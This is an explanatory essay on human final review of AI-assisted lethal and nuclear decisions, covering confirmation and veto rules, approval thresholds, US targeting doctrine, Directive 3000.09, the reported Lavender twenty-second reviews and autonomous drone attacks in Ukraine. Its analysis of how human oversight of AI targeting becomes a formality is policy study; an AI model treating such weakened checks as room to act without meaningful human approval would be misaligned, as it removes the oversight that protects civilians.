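# Human final review of high-stakes AI decisions and the accountability of reviewers

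## What is a final review, and which decisions need one?

A final review is the last human check on a decision before it takes effect. Another person or a machine has already chosen a target, passed a sentence or drafted an order, and the reviewer approves or stops it. Armies and courts relied on such checks long before computers, especially for death sentences. The checks matter again because AI systems now help to pick the people and places that armed forces attack. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas (2026) reported that the US military used AI more in the Iran war than in any earlier conflict, and that tools such as Anthropic's Claude sifted satellite and signals data to flag possible targets. Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to take part. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023)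 put the number of US government policies with some requirement of this kind at over forty.

### One strike, step by step

In a simplified example of an air strike, software searches images and intercepted signals, marks a building as a probable weapons store and ranks it among other candidates. This is only a recommendation. An analyst compares the entry with recent imagery and either discards it or writes a strike proposal. A legal adviser then assesses whether the building is a lawful target and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. The adviser gives advice but, in this example, can neither order nor forbid the strike. The commander reads the file and decides whether to strike. If the commander approves, an aircrew carries out the strike.

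The sequence is plausible. Lyngaas describes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer demonstrating how Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, moves potential targets into a "workflow" for military leaders. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* treats legal review and command authorisation as essential even when Maven sorts the intelligence.

In this chain, the analyst is the decision maker, meaning the person whose choice a review examines. The adviser and the commander are reviewers, and the commander is the final reviewer because hers is the last approval the strike needs. The label depends on her place in the chain, not her rank. If a general must approve whatever the commander has approved, the general becomes the final reviewer and the commander becomes a decision maker. Two or more reviews of the same decision make up a layered review.

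A final reviewer can judge only the cases that reach her. In military targeting, for example, the commander never sees the buildings that the software ranked too low for anyone to open, and she sees the others as the software and the analyst have described them. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* treats this as the main difference from older weapons. A guided missile carries out a choice that a human has already made, whereas targeting software produces an assessment before any human has made one.

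Commanders cannot sign everything, so they delegate some powers of decision or review to subordinates, with or without limits. A commander might let a deputy approve strikes on isolated military vehicles but keep the power to approve any strike near a hospital. The power she keeps is called a reserved power. People do something similar with machines. According to War on the Rocks, automated air defences complete engagements without human intervention, but they follow parameters that a human set in advance. The human decision comes earlier and covers a whole class of shots.

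### What silence means

A final review can follow a confirmation rule, under which nothing happens until the reviewer says yes, or a veto rule, under which the act proceeds unless the reviewer says no. If the commander does not answer because she is asleep, the radio link is down, or forty other files are waiting, the strike lapses under a confirmation rule and goes ahead under a veto rule.

SKYbrary, an aviation-safety reference site, reproduces a scale of levels of automation that lists confirmation and veto as adjacent levels. At level 5, the computer carries out its recommendation only after the human approves it. At level 6, the computer carries it out automatically unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. An inattentive reviewer therefore blocks both good and bad actions at level 5 but lets both through at level 6.

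Under the veto rule for the US Army's Patriot missile batteries, operators had ten seconds to reject a computer solution (Cummings, 2006, *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*). During the 2003 war in Iraq, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The EU's AI Act has a confirmation rule, which requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those that identify people biometrically (as summarised in The Conversation's *Human oversight of AI systems may not be as effective*).

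Whether a review follows a veto rule or a confirmation rule depends on what happens if the reviewer does nothing, not on the wording on the screen. If the system acts anyway when time runs out, it follows a veto rule, even if the button is marked "approve". A proposal that expires after an hour without a signature is under a confirmation rule. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) gives a case that is hard to classify. The US Army's C-RAM gun detects and tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds, and an operator certifies the target. But the window before the gun fires automatically is usually short, and the system can operate without human input.

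Writers on AI more often speak of "the loop". A human is in the loop when the system cannot act until a person approves, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Having a human in the loop is confirmation applied to a machine. Having a human on the loop resembles a veto but is looser, because a veto strictly requires notice of the act and time to stop it. A person watching a group of drones may be able to halt them all and still have no chance to stop one particular shot. JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from a NATO-affiliated air-power centre, uses an older pair of terms for much the same contrast, "management by consent" and "management by exception".

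DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would drop the term "loop" altogether, because whether a person is "in" or "on" the loop depends on where the loop is drawn. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead, even though the driver does the same things in both cases. Asking what happens when the reviewer stays silent avoids much of this problem, if one first specifies the act being reviewed.

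Under either rule, there is a person whom others can question afterwards. Answerability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it. Liability is exposure to a legal penalty or to damages. One often exists without the other. In February 2026 a US strike hit an elementary school in Iran. Lyngaas reports that Iranian state media put the number of children killed at 168 or more, and that some Democrats in Congress pressed the Pentagon on whether AI was partly at fault. They were demanding answerability, and a complete answer would not by itself make anyone liable. Conversely, a state can pay damages to a family while no official ever explains what went wrong.

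### Acts that nobody can undo

Answerability and liability both apply after the act, which is good enough for many decisions. A benefits office that wrongly stops a payment can restore it with interest, and reviewing only the cases that people complain about costs less than checking every file.

An act is irreversible when nobody can restore what it changed, in the respects that matter. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives a stricter test for the actions of AI agents, which are programs that change files, accounts or databases on a user's behalf. An action can be exactly undone only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The third condition is easy to overlook. Deleting a public message does not make its readers forget it, and restoring an old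 copy of a file can wipe out work a colleague has added since.

The test comes from software, but it works well enough for decisions about people. An appeal court can free a prisoner, but it can't give back the years he has already served. A killing fails the test's first requirement, because an appeal can correct the record and compensation can reach the family, but neither can help the person who died. The prospect of later punishment may make the next strike planner more careful, but that benefits other people. Waghmare and Sufi make the related point that even when an act allows compensation, serious harm can occur before the compensation arrives.

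EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, treats oversight of a running system as the kind that may matter most, because an operator can still step in before the output takes effect. This is a reason to check decisions beforehand, but checks take time and attention, so somebody has to choose which decisions get one.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and attack software, lists criteria that also work outside computing. They are how severe the harm would be if the action were wrong, whether and how quickly anyone could undo it, how the time available compares with the time a competent person needs to review it, whether there is an independent way to check it, and whether an adversary can shape the inputs. The paper ranks reversibility first, because "reversibility converts an error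 into a cost". If a decision must be made in less time than a competent review takes, a reviewer cannot approve each action individually, however grave the action.

The strongest candidates for a final review are therefore grave, irreversible acts that leave enough time to examine them. But a refusal can also be irreversible. If a reviewer blocks the interception of a real missile, people die who can't be saved by a later approval.

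### How sure must the reviewer be?

A reviewer can err by approving a decision that should have been stopped (wrongful approval) or by refusing one that should have gone through (wrongful refusal). A reviewer could avoid all wrongful approvals by refusing everything, so a sensible standard has to count both kinds of error against the reviewer.

Let p be the probability that the act is right, given all that the reviewer knows. Let B be what acting rightly gains, and H what acting wrongly costs, each compared with not acting. Refusal then counts as zero, and the expected value of approval is

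pB − (1 − p)H

This is positive when pB is greater than (1 − p)H. Collecting the terms in p gives the approval threshold:

p > H/(H + B)

If a wrong strike is 19 times as bad as a right one is good, then H = 19B and the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. If a reviewer approves a hundred proposals at p = 0.95, about 95 will be right, for a benefit of 95B, and about 5 will be wrong, for a harm of 5 × 19B, which is also 95B. At p = 0.90, the benefit is 90B and the harm is 190B, so even 90 per cent certainty is much too low to justify approval.

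The rule comes from medicine, where a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1/(1 + B/H), which is the same quantity, and credit it to Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*. B is the difference that treatment makes to a sick patient, so it is also what a sick patient loses when treatment is wrongly refused.

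One can also use the formula to infer H from the threshold. A headquarters that approves strikes at p = 0.8 behaves as if a wrong strike were only four times as bad as a right one is good, whatever its published policy. Irreversibility raises the threshold. If a later remedy could make good half of the harm, H would fall from 19B to 9.5B and the threshold to about 0.905. If someone could reverse the error completely at a loss of B/4, a probability above 0.2 would be enough.

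The p in the formula is the probability that the act is right, which may differ a good deal from the confidence score on a screen. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against double counting, because the classic rule assumes that the probability and the outcomes are independent. An analyst who lowers p because a mistake would be terrible, and then includes the same harm in H, has counted it twice. Their extended model lets the decision maker give harms more or less weight than benefits, so two officers with identical evidence can reach different thresholds without either making an arithmetic error. The calculation cannot make an unlawful strike lawful, however high p is.

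Often the reviewer can wait rather than say yes or no at once. Pauker and Kassirer worked out two thresholds for the probability of disease, for doctors who can order a test. Below the lower threshold they withhold treatment, above the upper one they treat without testing, and between the two they test first. *Metis AI* (2026), a paper on tasks that resist automation, draws the same kind of lesson from the economists Dixit and Pindyck. Committing to an irreversible act with an uncertain outcome, when you can choose the timing, is like exercising a financial option. It gives up the chance to decide later with better knowledge, so acting now should require a stronger case.

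With H = 19B and p = 0.96, the proposal clears the threshold, and immediate approval is worth 0.96B − 0.76B = 0.20B. If one more day of surveillance would settle whether the target is genuine, the commander could wait and strike only if it is, which raises the expected value to 0.96B. Waiting is then the better choice unless the delay itself reduces the expected value by more than 0.76B. The reduction may well be smaller than that for a parked vehicle, but a missile in flight leaves no time for another day of surveillance.

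### Safeguard or formality?

Officials present a final human check as what makes AI in war acceptable. According to Lyngaas, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a video quoted by DefenseScoop that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who hold this view tend to have someone like Stanislav Petrov in mind. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a computerised warning of American missiles was false and did not pass it on to his superiors.

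Critics reply that a human can be present without exercising judgement. DiNapoli objects that the phrase "human in the loop" applies as well to a person who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on as to one who understands the inputs and can shape the result. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, doubts that the mere presence of an authorising human can be the central safeguard. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported a similar worry from a hearing in Washington in September. One concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Another is that the reviewer may have no independent information to check the output against. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* rejects the idea that an operator under extreme time pressure, who knows no more than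 the system does, can reliably override its individual decisions.

Suppose the reviewer stops a share c of the wrong proposals and a share f of the right ones. Compared with letting everything through, the review avoids an expected harm of (1 − p)cH and forgoes an expected benefit of pfB. At p = 0.95 and H = 19B, these are 0.95cB and 0.95fB, so the review is worthwhile only if c is larger than f, before counting any delay. A reviewer who approves everything has c = f = 0 and prevents no errors. The two sides disagree about the size of c, which is an empirical question. Petrov's admirers assume it is high, while the critics suspect that time pressure and thin information push it towards zero.

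A human reviewer can also serve purposes other than catching errors. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles, including protecting the dignity of the people a decision affects, slowing the process down, and giving the law someone to hold responsible. A reviewer who never catches a mistake might still fill some of these roles. DiNapoli reads the same list as an argument against having a human in the loop, because a standard that a "warm body" can meet does not govern anything.

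The doubters also disagree on a remedy. War on the Rocks calls on allied governments to decide now which judgements should stay human and to redesign oversight around them. Modern War Institute would put more emphasis on control at the design stage and on watching for signs that the whole system is failing. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* adds that keeping the human step can be both a safeguard and a disadvantage against an enemy that has removed its own.

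## Who approves a lethal strike when AI proposes the target?

In the US armed forces, a commander approves the strike, and how senior that commander must be depends largely on how many civilians the strike is likely to kill. Software can propose a target and a lawyer can object to it, but neither can order the attack. US policy also permits weapons that select targets themselves once activated. A commander who uses one approves the weapon, the area and the time, and may never see the target.

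### From objective to strike

The armed forces call their procedure joint targeting, because the services share it. The manual is Joint Publication 3-60, and the 2018 edition is the latest that the public can read, according to a Bloomberg report of June 2026 that NDTV republished. It divides the work into six phases:

1. The commander of the whole operation sets the objectives and gives guidance on what the force should attack.
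2. Intelligence staff develop targets. They work out what a building or unit does for the enemy and collect the evidence in a file. Other staff check the intelligence, then check that an attack would serve the objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that limit when troops may use force.
3. Planners match each target with possible weapons and estimate the effects, including harm to civilians.
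4. The commander approves a ranked list of targets and assigns forces to it.
5. Units plan the mission and carry it out, after checking that the target is still what the file describes.
6. Analysts assess the damage and recommend whether to attack again.

An AI recommendation usually enters in phase 2, so on paper several people examine it before anyone fires. The protection they give depends on whether they have different information. If one program found the building, combined the sensor data and estimated how many people were inside, the analyst, the planner and the commander may all be reading its output.

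The six phases suit a target that planners can study for days. A missile launcher that has just driven out of a tunnel leaves much less time, so phase 5 contains a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Here the approval may come within minutes, from an officer in an operations centre who holds target engagement authority, the power to order an attack on a particular target. Senior commanders delegate this power with limits on the kind of target, the area and the expected harm to civilians. (Nuclear weapons have a separate chain of approval.)

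### When approval moves up the chain

The military calls unintended harm to civilians and their property collateral damage. The public 2009 version of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction for estimating it, CJCSI 3160.01, reduces the method to five questions. Has the staff positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon or method reduce the harm and still achieve the objective? If not, how many civilians is the attack likely to kill or injure? And is that harm excessive compared with the military advantage, or large enough that a higher commander must decide?

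The analysis has five levels, and staff move to a more detailed one only when necessary. If a simple check shows no civilian building close enough to be affected, they can stop there. At the fifth level, they estimate casualties from each building's size and type and the number of people who usually occupy it at the time of the strike.

The rules for a campaign can set a cut-off for estimated civilian deaths. A commander may approve strikes below it but must send the others to a higher authority. The cut-offs vary between campaigns and are usually secret, but one from the 2003 invasion of Iraq became public. In July 2003, Michael Gordon reported in the *New York Times* that air commanders had needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and all were approved.

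Rumsfeld stopped none of the strikes submitted to him, but the rule requiring his approval may still have been useful because planners knew about it. They could choose a smaller bomb or a different hour to bring the estimate of civilian deaths under 30, or drop proposals they didn't want to defend to him. We can't infer from the number of approvals how often they did either.

The casualty estimate used for the cut-off assumes that the target is correctly identified, a weakness that matters more when software proposes the targets. Suppose a building is listed as a weapons store with no civilians nearby. The estimate is zero, so a fairly junior commander can approve the strike. But suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the building is really a school with 150 children inside. Even a planner who included that chance would expect only 0.02 × 150 = 3 deaths, well below a cut-off of 30. A junior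 commander could therefore approve a strike on a misidentified school, while a strike on a correctly identified target beside a crowded street would need a senior officer's approval. A rule based on the worst plausible mistake would catch more of these cases, but it would also send far more files to senior officers.

A cut-off on the expected civilian deaths from each strike also leaves the total across strikes unlimited. One hundred strikes expected to kill 9 civilians each would all fall below a cut-off of 10, with an expected total of 900 deaths. This matters if AI lets a headquarters produce targets faster.

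### What the lawyer can stop

Article 82 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to make legal advisers available to commanders. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol, but both attach lawyers to headquarters that plan strikes. The two countries differ over what happens when a lawyer objects to a strike.

In the United States, the commander decides whether to strike after receiving a lawyer's advice. A commander may reject advice that a strike would be unlawful, but if the lawyer was right, the commander has ordered an unlawful attack. The usual justification for this arrangement is that whoever makes the decision should answer for the result. In the passages NDTV quotes, the 2026 edition of the targeting manual keeps to this principle by making commanders responsible for compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tool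 they use.

In Israel, the Military Advocate General heads the army's legal corps, and Israeli officials describe that office's legal opinions as binding on commanders. The corps's lawyers answer to the Military Advocate General on legal matters, not to the commander they advise. An Israeli legal adviser who declares a strike unlawful should therefore be able to stop it, whereas an American adviser can only try to persuade the commander.

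The difference may matter less in practice than on paper. A binding opinion protects people only if someone asks for it, and lawyers may assess a general policy once without assessing each strike under it. The lawyer also works from the same file as the commander. If that file wrongly lists a school as a barracks, an American lawyer and an Israeli one could both find the strike lawful.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

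While the people described so far approve strikes, a different set of officials approves the weapons themselves under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive's central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define "appropriate levels".

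The definitions it does give depend on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular column of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A drone sent to destroy one column is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to destroy any tank of a certain model within ten kilometres is autonomous.

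| Kind of weapon | Who selects the target | Senior review under the directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode intended | An operator | No |
| Autonomous and supervised, defending bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones against attacking equipment | The weapon | No |
| Autonomous, using only non-lethal and non-kinetic force against equipment | The weapon | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon | The weapon | Yes, before formal development and again before fielding |

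The senior review is a confirmation rule that requires three officials to approve a weapon before development and again before fielding. Before development, they are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon stays within the area and time its commander intended, that operators can understand and deactivate it, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantially changed weapon needs a new review. The deputy secretary can waive the review requirement in cases of urgent military need.

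Once these officials have approved the tank-hunting drone, a field commander can use it repeatedly without going back to them. Nobody has to approve the attack on any particular tank. The commander must still use the drone with appropriate care and obey the law of war, but decides before launch whether using it in a given area for a given period meets those requirements.

The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon covers systems that need no approval for each target, and it sets out procedures for officials to authorise some of them. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 text, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the department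 uses autonomous capabilities. That is wrong in the sense of "in the loop" used here.

Software that only recommends targets may escape the senior review, although a program that ranks a thousand buildings for a commander could influence far more deaths than one new missile. The directive doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons, and it lets a semi-autonomous weapon use autonomy to identify, cue and rank targets as long as an operator keeps control of the final selection. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of software that fuses data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a related gap. Some weapons can technically act autonomously, but the Pentagon fields them as semi-autonomous, so only policy requires an operator's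 decision.

Outsiders can't judge how strict the senior review is. A spokesperson refused to discuss how it applies to any particular weapon in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The department was still saying little three years later, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress has at least legislated on the notification of waivers, as AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records.

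KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors questioned officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's 2021 tenets for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach those tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

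It is worrying that three officials couldn't say whether their own projects would have a monitoring regime, because Directive 3000.09 requires reviewers to verify before fielding that one exists. But these answers don't show that anyone broke the directive. The tenets come from a memo and aren't binding rules, some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten projects are a small sample.

### The new doctrine and the missing update

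In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting manual without announcing it. The manual is unclassified, but the department hasn't published it, so the public knows of it through a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

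That would be a move from "human in the loop" to "human on the loop", and perhaps further, since the published quotations include no guarantee that the person would be notified of each attack or have time to stop it. The manual also warns that commanders must avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix states that automation doesn't replace human thinking.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. That statement is compatible with the new chapter, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter looks ahead. The statement doesn't specify which decisions count as critical. The chapter by itself doesn't change who can approve a strike today, though it does show what the manual's writers expect.

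On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's second title for the defense secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required yearly reviews after that. The memorandum calls for AI that respects the chain of command and operational authorities, but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which a human on the loop could satisfy. It also provides for a classified annex, so the public may never see some of the rules.

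A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth, worried that a rapid rewrite could endanger US troops and allies (Gallego, 2026). He asked what would offset the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon had already clashed with Anthropic in February and March, when the company refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

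No updated directive appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, from the week of the deadline, still describes the update as forthcoming. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting manual. Until a replacement appears, the 2023 text is the best public guide to the policy.

The department has also been building the organisation that will use these weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to reach initial operational capability, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

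### Lavender and twenty seconds of review

The best-known allegation about hurried human approval concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published a report by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described Lavender, a system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that at its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

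According to the report, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time, and then gave officers general permission to use its lists. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Sources also said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant in the first weeks of the war.

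At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Checking only that the target is a man would catch a case where a militant's phone had passed to his wife, but it would miss a male relative or a civil defence worker whose behaviour resembled a militant's. Such a check can't raise the probability that a name is right much above the initial 90 per cent. By the threshold formula given earlier, and ignoring any harm to the militant's family, approval at p = 0.9 makes sense only if a wrong strike is at most nine times as bad as a right one is good.

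If the account is accurate, the army made the most important decision when it accepted the lists as a whole. The officer with 20 seconds was formally the final reviewer, but had little chance to find out that Lavender was wrong about a particular man.

The Israeli military rejected this description. It told the *Guardian* that it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and assess the expected civilian harm in each case.

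The two accounts conflict over what Lavender does, but less over how long officers spent on each name. A directive can require an independent examination that officers under pressure skip. Records of when officers opened and approved each file could test the claim that reviews took 20 seconds. Without them, the evidence is anonymous testimony from six people with inside knowledge and an official denial that mostly describes the rules. The testimony deserves to be taken seriously, but it can't establish how common such short reviews were.

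### The school in Minab

The US strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 might seem to be what critics of AI targeting had predicted. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. NDTV's report gives an estimate of 120 children killed, while Iranian state media, as Lyngaas reported, put the number at 168 or more. The Pentagon announced an investigation.

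Neither report establishes that AI had a role in choosing the school. Members of Congress can reasonably ask whether it did, given the military's wide use of AI in the war, but an old map, a mistaken analyst or a missile that missed the base could each have produced the same result without AI.

To show that AI contributed to the strike, investigators would need to establish which coordinates the weapon received, who or what first entered them, whether software had labelled or ranked the building, and what the commander saw before approving the strike. The case would support the critics if a program had flagged the school as part of the base and the reviewers had no independent information about the building. It would support the opposite conclusion if a human had entered the wrong coordinates and an available program would have detected the school.

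In the NDTV report, some targeting experts suggest automatically checking targets against public sites such as Google Maps and sending any anomaly to a human. This would address the weakness of the casualty cut-off, because a target listed as military but marked online as a school would go to a reviewer whatever its casualty estimate.

### Drones that nobody directs to a target

In some attacks reported from Ukraine, no human approved the individual target. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes two such attacks and argues for a treaty.

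In a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in 2024, ten drones attacked a field and killed at least two combatants. These were probably the first killings of humans by fully autonomous drones. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI identified the targets and that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the selected area.

A human did decide to release the drones over that field. But whoever approves an area approves an attack on everyone the drones find in it, so approving an area requires more certainty than approving a single strike. Suppose ten people are in the field and each is, independently, a lawful target with probability 0.98. The probability that all ten are lawful targets is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 0.82. A commander who would approve a strike on each person at 98 per cent certainty might not approve an attack on the whole field at 82 per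 cent.

The second attack killed three civilians in Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region in July 2026. Russian operators had programmed a small drone resembling a model aeroplane to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Forensic analysis showed that it flew without a link to an operator and steered itself with a commercial Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering.

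Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators chose a category of target, not a victim. That may be right, but this case is less clear than Bakhmut. If the operators picked those particular tanks, the weapon would look semi-autonomous under the American definitions, and the deaths would have resulted from bad flying after a human chose the target. If they told it to look for propane tanks and it found some, the machine selected the target. Either way, nobody could have called it off once it was in the air.

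Directive 3000.09 addresses this problem for American weapons. A weapon that can't complete its attack within the commander's intended limits must stop or request more input from the operator. A jammed drone can't reach the operator, so it would have to stop. But the rule doesn't help if the drone misidentifies its target while operating within the permitted area and time.

The evidence for both attacks is weaker than it looks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz relies on earlier news reports and includes no response from either government. The only participant he quotes is a drone manufacturer, which has a commercial interest.

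### Two years to draft an instrument

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted them to finish a binding agreement by the end of that year. The parties instead agreed to give a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument, according to Anews.

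The experts will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, so the conference left open whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. The convention's parties decide by consensus, so even a majority that large can't adopt a binding text over a state's objection.

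The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Its proposal would prohibit another attack like the one in Bakhmut, where the drones targeted soldiers. A drone that targets propane tanks or a gun that shoots down incoming rockets might stay legal under restrictions if its behaviour were predictable enough.

The experts start from a draft that covers human control before and during the use of a weapon. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that control during use means little once jamming has cut the link, because humans can then influence the strike only through choices they made before launch. An instrument that required a human to approve each target would prohibit flights without a link unless the human had chosen the target in advance. If it required only "appropriate" judgement, as the American directive does,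 states could keep disagreeing about whether approving a field is enough.

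## Who can order a nuclear launch, and who can stop it?

In the United States, only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons, and nobody has a formal power to veto the order. By contrast, a field commander who wants to bomb a building beside a crowded street may need a superior's approval. The officers who pass on and carry out a nuclear order check that it came from the President. They must refuse an illegal order, but no rule requires them to judge whether a legal one is wise.

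Officials call the President's exclusive power to order a nuclear launch "sole authority." *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, traces its first written form to a 1948 National Security Council paper, which left the decision to the President whenever he thought it necessary. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs Congress, says the power comes from the President's constitutional role as commander in chief and that neither Congress nor the military can overrule a launch order.

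### From warning to launch

The United States designed its nuclear launch system with a surprise Soviet attack in mind. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch almost at once, and ground radars can pick up the missiles about ten minutes later. Staff at Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, and at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning command, judge whether the attack looks real. If it does, they add more senior people to a conference call, and finally the President. An aide who is always near the President carries the "football", a briefcase with secure communications and a book of prepared strike options. The President can choose one of these options, ask for a new one or do nothing.

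To order a launch, the President proves his identity with a code on a card called the "biscuit". The Pentagon's command centre then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. Missile crews compare the authentication codes with a sealed set from their safe, and two officers in each crew then turn their keys together. By Knight-Boyle's account, land-based missiles could fire two minutes after the crews receive the order and submarine missiles after about 15, and nobody can recall them.

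Missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts therefore think the President would have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch. Defenders of the present system point out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* that he can also wait, because many US weapons would survive a first strike and no policy requires a launch while enemy missiles are in flight.

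In that scenario, the President is the final reviewer of a warning that sensors and officers have put together. The political scientist Peter Feaver contrasts it with cases where the President wakes the military. The technical steps are the same, but there is no deadline, and nobody reviews the President's decision. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would first ask his own operations centre, and then the President, why the President was calling about nuclear weapons. These questions could slow a launch, but the President doesn't have to give answers that satisfy anyone.

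### What the codes and keys check

The command centre uses the biscuit, the card of codes the President carries, to confirm that the caller is the President. The crews use the codes in the message to confirm that it came from the command centre. Neither check covers the reason for the strike, so an order to start a war on a whim would pass both.

The two-person rule, which requires at least two people to act together, guards against someone trying to launch without an order. One officer can't turn both keys, and the crew can't unlock its missiles without codes that arrive with the order. A submarine launch reportedly needs four people. Knight-Boyle considers the risk of an unauthorised launch extremely low.

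The rule is a much weaker barrier to an authorised launch. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and only two crews need to turn their keys, so the missiles would launch even if the other three refused. If each of the ten officers independently had a one in ten chance of refusing, each crew would have an 81 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9) of turning its keys, and the chance of at least two crews doing so would be more than 99 per cent. The low threshold makes sense because the system has to work even after an enemy has destroyed some of the crews.

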